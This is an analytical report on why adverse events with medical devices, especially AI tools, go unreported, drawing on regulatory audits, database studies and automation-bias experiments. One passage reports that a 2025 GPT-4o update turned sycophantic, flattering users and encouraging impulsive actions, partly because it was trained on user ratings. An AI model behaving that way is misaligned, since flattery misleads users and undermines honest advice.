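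Once hospitals had to report device problems, they reported far fewer than Congress expected. According to GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997), the Congressional Budget Office had predicted about 40,000 extra reports a year, but hospitals and other user facilities sent about 3,200. Between 1992 and 1995, manufacturers reported 5,976 deaths to the FDA, while user facilities reported 978. If user facilities should have reported every death that manufacturers did, they failed to report about five in six.

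This is a rough estimate, because the auditors compared totals and did not match individual deaths. Manufacturers and hospitals also had different reporting criteria. A manufacturer had to report any death that a health professional attributed to a device, even if the manufacturer disagreed, whereas a hospital had to report a death only if it believed that the device had contributed. The FDA nevertheless concluded from its own figures for 1993 that there was "obviously gross underreporting or misunderstanding". Misunderstanding was part of it, since the law didn't require at least 57% of the reports that user facilities sent to the FDA.

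Researchers have also compared FDA reports on surgical robots with complications that appeared in court records and the press. This method can identify events that nobody reported properly, but it can't reliably show how often this happens, because few complications lead to a lawsuit or a news story. Martin Makary, a surgeon who contributed to this work, called the reporting system "haphazard and inconsistent", according to CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal.

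Even R can be hard to establish. Makary's group found 245 reports of death or serious injury in nearly 12 years of FDA data on robot-assisted keyhole surgery. Alemzadeh and colleagues searched the same database with language-processing software and found 539 reports of death or injury from 2000 to 2012. Their data end in 2013 but are still the most comprehensive on surgical robots, according to the July 2026 review *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*.

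The main estimates of underreporting therefore cover 1984 to 1995. The FDA's yearly device files have grown more than fiftyfold since 2000, but that growth doesn't show what share of events still goes unreported. No later study seems to have traced problems from hospital to regulator as the GAO did.

### Late, misfiled, hidden and incomplete reports

A report that reaches the FDA can still arrive too late to be of much use. In the 1997 audit, user facilities had sent 40% of required reports of death or serious injury (746 of 1,875) after the deadline of ten working days. Aequitron sent one of its death reports a year after the death and another nine months after.

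In a 2025 *BMJ* study, Everhart and colleagues examined late reporting by manufacturers. *From Registry to Reality* (Holtzman and Redberg, 2025) cites their work and lists late reports among the reasons regulators miss safety problems. Redberg also co-wrote the *BMJ* study.

The surgical robot data suggest that late reports can greatly distort a trend. Of the 1,535 reports of death or injury that Alemzadeh and colleagues collected, 996 reached the FDA in 2013 alone, which would have looked like a sudden surge in harm to anyone counting reports by arrival date. But when they sorted the events by the date they happened, they found that the rate per operation had been fairly constant since 2007. Two-thirds of all the operations are very unlikely to have taken place in 2013, so many of that year's reports must have concerned earlier operations.

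The FDA has also been slow to review the reports it receives. In the mid-1990s it let about 48,900 malfunction reports pile up, some for nearly two years, while it prioritized reports of deaths and serious injuries. Holtzman and Redberg cite a government review which found that the agency had documented reading far fewer than half of the reports from 2003 to 2007 within 60 days.

Putting deaths and injuries first works only if reporters use the right category. Alemzadeh and colleagues found 160 reports that described a patient injury but were labelled "Malfunction" or "Other". Another 1,391 reports were labelled as injuries, so about one injury report in ten was mislabelled. During the backlog of the 1990s, an injury filed as a malfunction could have waited with the other malfunction reports.

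Adverse event reports can also include harm that the device did not cause. Babic and colleagues found only two deaths among the AI device reports they collected. Both involved users of a blood glucose meter, and both reports indicated that the meter was not to blame.

Some reports never become public. Until 2019, the FDA's alternative summary reporting programme let certain manufacturers send periodic summaries instead of individual reports, and it kept those summaries out of MAUDE, the public database. A doctor or researcher who searched MAUDE for a device covered by the programme could have wrongly concluded that it had few problems. In Britain, the public can read manufacturers' notices about corrective action but not the reports of harm that may have prompted them, according to *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* (2024), the protocol for a review of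 AI device reports in three countries.

Finally, reporters leave fields blank. User facilities sent about 12,700 reports between 1992 and 1995. Of these, 5,865 were missing information on what happened to the patient, and 1,367 were missing the type of device. FDA staff then had to ask the facility for these details.

### Morcellators and Essure

Surgeons use power morcellators to cut up tissue inside the body and remove it through a small incision, often during a hysterectomy or fibroid surgery. If the patient has an undetected cancer, the device can spread it through her abdomen. Surgeons had used morcellators for about two decades before the FDA warned of this danger in 2014, and reports of it reached the agency years too late to serve as an early warning.

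The morcellator cut tissue as designed, so nobody in the operating theatre would have seen it fail. When the cancer turned up elsewhere, doctors could easily have assumed that it had spread by itself. An AI tool that writes a believable wrong dose is therefore more like the morcellator than like a pump that stops.

The FDA later inspected 17 hospitals that had experienced adverse events with morcellators or duodenoscopes but had no matching report in its database. Duodenoscopes, which are used to examine the intestine, had spread infections because they are difficult to disinfect. The inspectors found that the hospitals weren't training staff adequately in the reporting rules, according to *FDA Investigation Finds Underreporting of Medical Device Problems*, an article on a law firm's website. The FDA chose these hospitals because their reports were missing, so the inspections are weak evidence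 of how common such gaps are.

Essure had the opposite problem, with a very large number of reports arriving in the last years it was sold. It was a contraceptive implant, two small metal coils that a doctor placed in the fallopian tubes to block them permanently. Women reported pain, bleeding and perforation of the uterus, among other harms. The FDA required a prominent warning in 2016, and the manufacturer, Bayer, stopped selling the device in the United States at the end of 2018, saying demand had fallen sharply.

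*Safety reporting of Essure medical device* (Zou, Davis and colleagues, 2023) found 4,994 reports about the device in the first ten months of 2018. Bayer submitted 90% of them, and user facilities submitted three. Six of the ten reports that involved a death originated with lawyers.

This pattern suggests stimulated reporting, in which publicity or lawsuits increase the number of reports without any increase in harm. Zou and colleagues didn't test for it. Doing so would have been difficult, because a test would have to separate recent injuries from old ones, and only 199 of the 500 reports they sampled at random gave the date of the event.

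Even if lawsuits prompted most of the reports, the injuries could still be real. In 71% of the sampled reports, the patient had already had surgery to remove the implant. Publicity can lead people to report harm they had kept to themselves, so a sudden rise in reports may partly reflect earlier underreporting.

A surge of reports about one product can also delay reports about others. Silicone breast implants accounted for nearly a third of manufacturers' reports from 1992 to 1994, and the FDA cited this unexpected volume as one cause of its backlog of malfunction reports.

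### The record on AI devices

Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports to 823 AI devices, but two products account for 63% of the reports. A bioMérieux system that identifies microbes had 319, and DarioHealth's blood glucose meter had 275. The average of slightly more than one report per device is therefore misleading.

Babic and colleagues put the concentration much higher, stating that fewer than five AI devices account for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for other devices. This is hard to reconcile with their breakdown by product category, in which the four largest categories contain 776 reports, or 82%. Four devices could exceed that share only if some of them appeared in more than one category. The reports are certainly concentrated, but the claim that they are more concentrated than reports for other devices is doubtful.

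About 91% of the AI reports concerned malfunctions, compared with 77% for other devices. They were also less complete:

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% may be too high, since the counts Babic and colleagues give for that field work out to 65%. It is also unclear whether AI contributed to the gaps. DarioHealth sells its meter directly to consumers, some of whom refused to help the company investigate or never replied to its messages. A company selling an ordinary glucose meter might have had the same trouble.

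Gaps in reporting matter more for AI because a model's accuracy can differ between hospitals and change after an update. An analyst therefore needs to know where and when an error occurred. If 20 hospitals each reported one wrong dose without a date, nobody could tell from the reports whether the errors began after the latest update.

A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. It compared FDA reports on these devices in MAUDE with manufacturers' recalls and with safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries.

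| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| MAUDE and European notices | 16 | 8 |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 |
| Neither | 826 | 22 |

Only 52 of the 903 devices, or about 6%, appeared in MAUDE. Of those, 27% had been recalled, compared with 3% of the rest, so reports do seem to be informative. But 29 of the 43 recalled devices had no report in MAUDE, and 22 had neither a report nor a European notice, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that a device has no faults.

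This doesn't measure underreporting, though. A manufacturer that finds a fault in its own tests may recall a device before anyone has a reportable problem with it. European notices can concern minor matters such as labelling errors, which wouldn't need a report in the United States. Ren and colleagues may also have missed some reports because they searched by device and manufacturer names.

They also found that manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices that lacked a clinical performance study, compared with 2.6% of those that had one. The evidence weakened once they accounted for other characteristics. Devices for which this information was missing had an estimated 1.39 times the risk of recall, but the 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference. The result was clearer for combinations of software and hardware, which had about 4.5 times the risk of standalone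 software.

### Safety, diligence or silence

The number of reports about a device doesn't prove that it is safe or dangerous. A high number may only mean that the manufacturer is diligent about reporting. Babic and colleagues raise this possibility for bioMérieux and DarioHealth and warn against concluding that either company's product is poor. Many of the reports on DarioHealth's glucose meter concerned user mistakes, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips.

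The two products that dominate the reports also both produce output that users can check. A laboratory can test a microbe by another method, and a person with diabetes can take a second reading. The output of radiology devices is harder to check because the right answer may emerge only months later or not at all. These devices made up 77% of those that Ren and colleagues studied, yet neither of the two products is a radiology device. Frequent use could also explain this pattern, since people with diabetes may use a meter several times a day. But if ease of checking is the main reason, the AI devices with the fewest reports include those whose errors are hardest to see.

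Summary reports make the counts even harder to interpret, and 552 of the 903 devices were eligible for a scheme that allows such reports for certain malfunctions.

### Why people don't report

Even people who notice a problem often don't report it. In many cases they don't know that they can or should. More than half of the hospital staff in the GAO's survey were unaware that they could report problems to the FDA. In 1993, two years after reporting became compulsory for user facilities, health departments in Colorado, Texas and Massachusetts surveyed 468 of them and found that only 46% knew about the requirements. The FDA had sent its guidance to more than 150,000 facilities and individuals the year before. One official thought that facilities had lost it or thrown it away, or that the people who had read it had since left.

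Reporting also takes time, and the person who does it often gets nothing in return. Bowsher noted that hospitals had acted locally to prevent a recurrence in 85% of cases, so in their view they had already dealt with the problem. They were almost twice as likely to report a problem outside the hospital when a warranty, service contract or exchange agreement covered the device, probably because a report could then get it repaired or replaced. A doctor who has corrected an AI tool's draft has no comparable reason to contact the developer.

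Fear of liability also discourages reports, especially when the user may have contributed to the harm. FDA officials and representatives of the medical community told the GAO this in the 1990s. It is consistent with the earlier hospital survey in GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986), in which staff were more likely to report problems they blamed on the manufacturer, such as a design flaw, than problems they blamed on a user. Fear of liability could be a serious obstacle to reporting failures of AI tools that require a person to approve their output, because a doctor who reports a wrong dose in a signed note also reveals that they signed it.

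People who report device problems seldom learn what came of their reports. Manufacturers and user facilities told the GAO that they didn't know how the FDA used their reports to protect the public. The agency didn't routinely record what had been done about a problem or share its analyses with hospitals. It is hard to know how much this reduced reporting, because the GAO collected opinions and didn't compare hospitals that received feedback with hospitals that didn't.

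For AI, the most important reason for underreporting may be doubt about what caused the harm. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists failure to connect the harm with the device among the main reasons for poor reporting. It predicted particularly few reports of indirect harm from AI, such as a wrong treatment that follows from a wrong output.

Aequitron's monitors show how a reasonable-looking check can lead a company not to report a death when it is unclear whether the device contributed. When families returned a monitor after a death, the company tested it and in most cases recorded that it was within specification. But the GAO pointed out that such a monitor could miss an episode because of the limits of its design, and a later test would find no broken part. Under the company's revised policy, it would report only if a malfunction was confirmed or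 observed. The FDA accepted the policy at first, and the government later acknowledged that this was a mistake.

An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a doctor complains that the note-drafting tool wrote 50 milligrams instead of 15. The developer runs the recording through the tool again, and this time it writes 15. Many AI models can give different outputs for the same input, so the second result doesn't show that the first never happened. A developer that reported only the errors it could reproduce would leave out many intermittent errors.

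## Whether users notice a plausible-looking error

Hospital staff who didn't report a faulty pump at least knew it was faulty. A doctor who signs a note containing the wrong dose may never find out, and people can't report an error they haven't noticed, even when reporting is mandatory.

### What the user can see

The note-drafting tool could fail in at least four ways:

- **It crashes.** There is no draft, so the doctor notices at once.
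- **It makes an obvious error.** The draft gives the dose as 50 kilograms, and anyone who reads it will see the mistake.
- **It makes a plausible-looking error.** The draft has 50 milligrams where the doctor said 15. The doctor could catch the error by remembering the conversation or replaying the recording, but nothing in the draft suggests a need to.
- **It makes an error that the doctor can't check at the time.** The patient speaks through an interpreter who leaves out a symptom, and the tool leaves it out too. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language can't tell.

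The interpreter problem is common in simulations. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two AI scribes, which, like the invented tool, listen to a visit and draft the note. One scribe carried 11 of the 20 interpreter errors into its notes, and the other carried 12.

Whether an error looks plausible also depends on who reads it. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. Two of the scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one consultation, the doctor said aloud that an examination wasn't possible, but the note still described the patient's rash under the examination heading. A doctor who remembers the call could easily spot this error, but the next doctor to open the record would have no reason to doubt the note.

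Such failures are hard even to count. Fox and colleagues found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes, but in a sample of those notes the figure ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on how strict the review was.

### How many errors doctors catch in AI drafts

The experiment closest to the note-drafting example is a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, which PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions, and the researchers checked whether the doctors edited them out before "sending" the replies.

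On average, the 20 doctors missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor fixed all four. For each faulty draft, at least 13 doctors missed the errors, so a single unusually hard draft can't explain the result. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

Doctors might do better with real notes, because they have just seen the patient and may remember the dose. But they might do worse, because real errors are much rarer. More than one in five drafts in the experiment were faulty, compared with 1 note in 1,000 in the invented example after the update. At that rate, a doctor who signs 20 notes a day would see a wrong dose about once every 50 working days, and people who almost never find an error probably look less carefully.

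Professionals catch far more errors when they are asked to look for them. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which Gertz and colleagues planted errors in 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of them, and less senior ones found 80%. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, trainees found just over half of the errors, while more experienced radiologists found between 69% and 94%. These figures can't be compared directly with Biro's, partly because Gertz and colleagues included spelling mistakes, which are visible in the text. Still, they suggest that doctors often miss errors in AI drafts because they aren't looking for them, rather than because they can't recognise them.

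Doctors in the Biro study caught omissions about as often as factual errors, according to Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, even though an omission leaves nothing on the page to question. AI reviewers had more trouble with omissions. Fox and colleagues gave language models pairs of notes, one with a planted error, and measured how often the models scored the faulty note lower. Guessing would give 50%. Across eight ways of setting up the reviewer, the models scored the faulty note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. A hospital that relied on such a model to check its notes could therefore miss many omissions.

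Software can also help people look for errors. In a preliminary study reported in *CARE* (2026), three clinicians reviewed AI summaries with and without flags marking possible omissions and invented content. All three highlighted more real omissions themselves when they had the flags. With only three participants, this is weak evidence.

Much less is known about how often doctors catch errors in routine use. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 doctors created 7,545 notes with an AI scribe over two months in 2024. They rated 356 of these notes for errors and reported accidental omissions in 18% of those they rated. Such ratings include only the errors that the doctors noticed, so they can't show how many the doctors missed. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker, the head of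 the patient-safety non-profit ECRI, similarly questioned how much protection a nominal human review provides when AI helps to read X-rays. A hospital can require a clinician to look at every image and still not know how often clinicians catch serious errors.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. They usually measure it by giving professionals some wrong advice and checking how much worse their decisions become.

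*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave doctors six written cases and the option of consulting ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

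In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), trainee radiologists received written descriptions of breast scans along with an AI estimate of cancer risk. The wrong estimates differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. The table shows how often the trainees chose the right next step, such as a biopsy.

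| Participants | Accuracy without planted errors | Accuracy with planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 27 radiologists: inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 27 radiologists: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 27 radiologists: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| 44 AI-trained doctors | 84.9% | 73.3% (all six cases, three with wrong advice) |
| 20 trainee radiologists: early-stage | 77.3% | 45.3% |
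| 20 trainee radiologists: advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The effect among the AI-trained doctors is larger than it looks, because their 73.3% includes three cases with correct advice. If they matched the other group's overall score of 84.9% on those three, they scored about 62% on the cases with wrong advice, which is substantially lower but still reasonably good.

Experience helped in both radiology studies, but by very different amounts. Wrong advice barely affected the advanced trainees, whereas it cut the accuracy of very experienced radiologists by almost half. One possible reason is that the trainees had written scan findings that contradicted a wildly wrong risk estimate, while the radiologists had to judge the images themselves.

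Accepting wrong advice also isn't always a sign of automation bias, because doctors sometimes make the same mistake without help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this in 260 difficult consultations between 13 family doctors and simulated patients. In some of them, an AI assistant ran in the background and the doctor couldn't see its suggestions. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's main diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. The difference could be due to chance.

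Overall, the assistant helped. The share of consultations in which the doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included the right one rose from 62.3% to 74.6%. One author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. The 38.8% is a problem for a reporting system whatever its cause, because a doctor who would have made the same mistake as the AI has no reason to think anything went wrong.

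Some evidence suggests that people are more sceptical of AI than of colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms that an AI system or another radiologist had already marked. The odds that they overturned a wrong opinion were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Telling them who had made the marks also led them to correct more errors. But the AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot, since some of its marks were on normal tissue.

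The same study found that reviewers caught some types of error far more often than others. They corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, 46% of those about small ones, and 21% of those about benign masses. This fits a finding cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check.

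Similar problems appear outside medicine. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two best answers made them more accurate when the model was right, but did not meaningfully help on the 76 questions it got wrong. This difference disappeared when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy, and experienced programmers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Wrong answers can also be fluent and include citations, and faulty code can pass its tests.

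The trials that used real language models, including the two published in autumn 2026, relied on GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o, which are much less capable than today's models. The difference matters less when researchers plant the errors, because the experiment then tests the people more than the model. But if newer models make fewer mistakes, users will have less practice at finding them and more reason to trust the output.

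### Patients and other lay users

Patients usually know less than doctors about what a correct answer looks like. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated medical answers without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written them. They rated low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers, and were willing to act on them. The study measured trust rather than whether participants could find a particular error, so it doesn't show how often users notice errors.

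The FDA raised the same concern in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency suggested tools for patients may be riskier than tools for professionals because patients may be unable to recognise a wrong output. The agency also warned that invented information may look authentic.

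Yet patients sometimes know things that a professional reviewer doesn't. A patient who reads the note of a telephone consultation knows that nobody examined them, and someone who has taken 15 milligrams of a drug for years may question a prescription for 50. Sidhu and colleagues point out that developers and deployers may be unable to detect some thinly spread harms unless the people affected report them. Such reporting works best if patients can see the output and know that an AI tool produced it.

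### From failures to reports

The number of reports depends on what happens after each failure:

**reports = failures × share noticed × share blamed on the tool × share reported**

Suppose someone notices 30% of the note-drafting tool's wrong doses, which is close to the catch rate in the Biro study. Suppose also that 30% of the people who notice an error blame the tool, rather than assuming the doctor misspoke or mistyped, and that 5% of those people report the error to the developer or a regulator.

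| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses a year | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Noticed (30%) | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Blamed on the tool (30%) | 450 | 900 |
| Reported (5%) | About 22 | 45 |

Even after the update, 400 hospitals would send a total of 45 reports a year, or about one per hospital every nine years, compared with one every 18 years before.

Doubling any of the shares doubles the number of reports, so how much each one matters depends on how far it could plausibly change. The next table changes one share at a time, using the 10,000 wrong doses after the update.

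| Share | Assumed value | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 30% (45 reports) | 10% (15 reports) | 90% (135 reports) |
| Blamed on the tool | 30% (45 reports) | 10% (15 reports) | 90% (135 reports) |
| Reported | 5% (45 reports) | 1% (9 reports) | 50% (450 reports) |

The high value for noticing is roughly what senior radiologists achieved when they were looking for errors. The values for reporting come from the GAO's hospital survey. The low one is based on reports that reached the FDA, and the high one on reports to anyone outside the hospital. The range for blame is a guess.

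On these assumptions, the share reported matters most. It is also the share that a regulator can influence most directly, through legal duties or easier forms. But even if people reported every error they noticed and blamed on the tool, there would be only 900 reports, or 9% of the wrong doses. For reports to exceed 9%, more people would have to notice the errors or connect them with the tool.

Users' failure to notice errors also affects which kinds appear in the reports. Suppose half of the wrong doses are ten times too high and half are only slightly wrong, and users notice 55% of the large errors but 5% of the small ones. Users still notice 30% of errors overall, and there are still 45 reports, but about 41 of them concern large errors. A developer who relied on the reports would conclude that small errors were rare, even though they were as common as large ones.

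The calculation also assumes that people stay equally alert. If doctors came to trust the tool and noticed only 15% of wrong doses after the update, there would be about 22 reports a year, the same as before, even though the error rate had doubled.

### When users notice what tests miss

Users sometimes catch failures that a developer's tests missed. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and it became sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update did well in automated tests and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no pre-release test specifically tracked sycophancy.

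OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article on the episode, describes users' complaints about the new behaviour. By Sunday the problem was clear to OpenAI from early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. By comparison, the FDA warned about power morcellators after they had been in use for about two decades.

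This is good evidence that users can detect a failure quickly, but sycophancy was unusually easy to detect. It affected many conversations at once, people could compare the model with the one they had used the week before, and they could recognise flattery without knowing the right answer. ChatGPT also had so many users that only a tiny proportion needed to complain for the problem to be noticed. If 100 million people had used the new version and 1 in 100,000 had complained, OpenAI would have received 1,000 complaints. A wrong dose, by contrast, appears in one note at a time, and the doctor needs to know the correct dose to recognise the error.

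Users' ratings of ChatGPT's answers were also misleading. OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, and thinks they probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. A developer that looked only at these ratings could have mistaken the failure for an improvement.

Incident data from large cloud services are another reason for optimism. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services, and automated monitors detected the rest. Chen and colleagues add that users often identify and report invalid outputs.

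Plausible-looking errors were a minority of the serious incidents, however. Among the high-severity cases that Chen and colleagues studied in detail, 49.8% involved slow or failing services, 35.7% involved failed deployments, and 14.5% involved invalid output, which included malfunctioning content filters as well as poor answers. The high share of human reports is also partly due to immature monitoring, since nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview.

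More importantly, the 38.3% is a share of detected incidents only. Suppose that 100 incidents occur, monitors detect ten of them and people detect another six. People would then account for 37.5% of detected incidents but would have noticed only 6% of all incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite the Microsoft figure as evidence of gaps in automated monitoring, and it supports that claim much better than the idea that users notice most failures.

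## Deciding whether the AI caused the harm

A doctor who learns that a patient took the wrong dose may not connect the error with the software that drafted the note. Attribution means deciding whether a product contributed to a harm and, if so, through which component. People rarely report a product they don't blame, so attribution affects whether anyone files a report. It also determines what needs fixing.

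### Three claims in one report

A report that links a patient's injury to an AI device could mean any of three things:

- The injury happened while the device was in use.
- The device contributed to the injury.
- The device's AI component contributed to the injury.

Babic and colleagues argue that device reports do not clearly separate these claims. Medical researchers often record only that the harm happened during or after treatment. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a plan for a review of clinical trials, defines an adverse event as a bad outcome that the treatment did not necessarily cause, and defines AI errors separately. This works in a trial because the researchers can check whether bad outcomes are more common among patients treated with the device than among other patients, but a database of reports has no comparison group.

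Suppose a patient stops breathing after taking 50 milligrams of a sedative instead of 15. The doctor used the note-drafting tool at the visit, but that alone proves very little. If the draft listed 50 milligrams and the pharmacist dispensed that dose, the tool contributed. But the tool's AI model may still have worked properly. For example, ordinary code might have pasted in a dose from another patient's record, and retraining the model wouldn't fix that.

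Part 803's low threshold for reporting is sensible, because a company that waited for proof would report late or never. But the low threshold also means the number of reports doesn't equal the number of injuries that devices caused, let alone the number that AI caused.

### One injury or a higher rate

It can be impossible to say whether AI caused a particular error even when it clearly makes such errors more common. In the simulated consultations that Cusacovich and colleagues ran, doctors made the same wrong diagnosis as the AI more often when they could see its suggestion. This difference could be due to chance. If it is real, then out of 100 consultations in which the doctor saw a wrong suggestion, about 56 would end in the same wrong diagnosis, and about 39 of those would have done so anyway. The AI would have caused the other 17, assuming that seeing the suggestion never prevented the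 mistake, but nobody could tell which 17 they were.

A tool can also cause injuries and still make patients safer overall. Suppose the note-drafting tool causes ten serious injuries a year, but doctors writing their own notes would have caused 15 through wrong doses. The recordings and drafts might prove that the tool caused each of the ten injuries, but withdrawing it would lead to five more a year. Investigating one injury can show what to fix, but deciding whether to withdraw the tool requires comparing injury rates with and without it.

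### Two deaths and a missed heart problem

Babic and colleagues found only two deaths among the AI device reports, and both show how the weakest of the three claims can be recorded as a death. In November 2018, a woman called DarioHealth to report that her husband, who used its glucose meter, had died, but it later became clear that his death was unrelated to the meter. A similar call came in February 2019 about a user who had many health problems, and nothing indicated that the meter was involved. Babic and colleagues regard both classifications as inaccurate.

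Reporting the deaths wasn't necessarily a mistake, since a company that has just heard of a death may not know the cause. But the explanation is in the narrative, while the event type is still "Death", so anyone who counts reports by event type will find two deaths linked to AI devices, even though neither report contains a reason to blame the device.

The missed heart problem is harder to classify. In January 2019, a hospital patient had a HeartFlow Analysis, which uses a CT scan to assess blood flow in the heart's arteries. The result was negative, but the patient later had serious chest pain, and another scan showed that the first result had been wrong. Doctors urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterisation, in which they thread a thin tube into the heart. HeartFlow reported an injury, then investigated and blamed an analyst's mistake rather than the software.

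Babic and colleagues consider "Injury" the wrong label because the device didn't cause the harm. That depends on what counts as the device. If HeartFlow sold the analyst's work as part of its service, the hospital paid for a result that was wrong. The company concluded only that the software wasn't at fault, and no outside body seems to have checked that conclusion.

Babic and colleagues want independent investigators to examine serious injuries and deaths before anyone files the reports. This would make the classifications more accurate but delay warnings about real faults. Investigators could avoid the delay by starting after the report arrives, with the cause marked as provisional until they finish.

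### The sinus surgery reports

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system, which had been on sale for about three years. Reuters later examined the FDA's reports on the system in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026).

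| | Before AI (about three years) | After AI (about four years) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of malfunctions and adverse events | 8 | At least 100 |
| Reports per year | About 3 | About 25 |
| People reported injured | 1 | At least 10 |

Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had given surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two other patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both sued, alleging that the AI had contributed. Acclarent denies the allegations.

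Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. The company also said that no credible evidence linked the system or its AI to the alleged injuries.

Integra is right that the reports don't prove causation, and the FDA gives the same warning about its database. But a report that the system displayed the wrong location describes a specific way it could have contributed to an injury, rather than only recording that an injury happened while the system was in use.

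The evidence against the AI itself is weaker. According to Acclarent, the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. A wrong instrument position could instead come from the tracking hardware or poor alignment between the scan and the patient. To tell these causes apart, an investigator would need to know which software version was running, whether the AI feature was on and what positions the system recorded.

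The roughly ninefold rise in reports per year doesn't show whether the AI caused the harm either. Surgeons may have used the system much more after 2021, and Reuters gave no figures for the number of operations. According to the lawsuits, the same surgeon performed both operations that led to strokes, so it is harder to separate the system's effect from other things the two cases had in common. The lawsuits may produce better evidence than the FDA's database, but a court order has kept some of the records from the public.

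### Was it the device or the user?

*From model failure to system harm*, a review of AI safety in healthcare, cites an analysis of 266 FDA reports on machine-learning devices from 2015 to 2021. The analysts searched MAUDE for reports on 508 devices from published lists, then kept only the 25 devices that regulatory documents or marketing materials described as using machine learning. Two researchers independently classified each report by its consequences and by whether the main problem lay in the device or in how someone used it.

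| Main problem | Reports | Reports that described harm |
|---|---|---|
| Device | 248 (93%) | 33 (13%) |
| Use | 18 (7%) | 10 (56%) |

Reports of use problems were about 4.2 times as likely to describe harm as reports of device problems (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). The reporting rules could produce much of this difference, so it does not establish that user mistakes are more dangerous than device faults. Manufacturers must report dangerous malfunctions even when nobody is hurt but can leave out harmless user errors, so such errors are probably missing from the data. Device problems also accounted for 33 of the 43 reports of harm.

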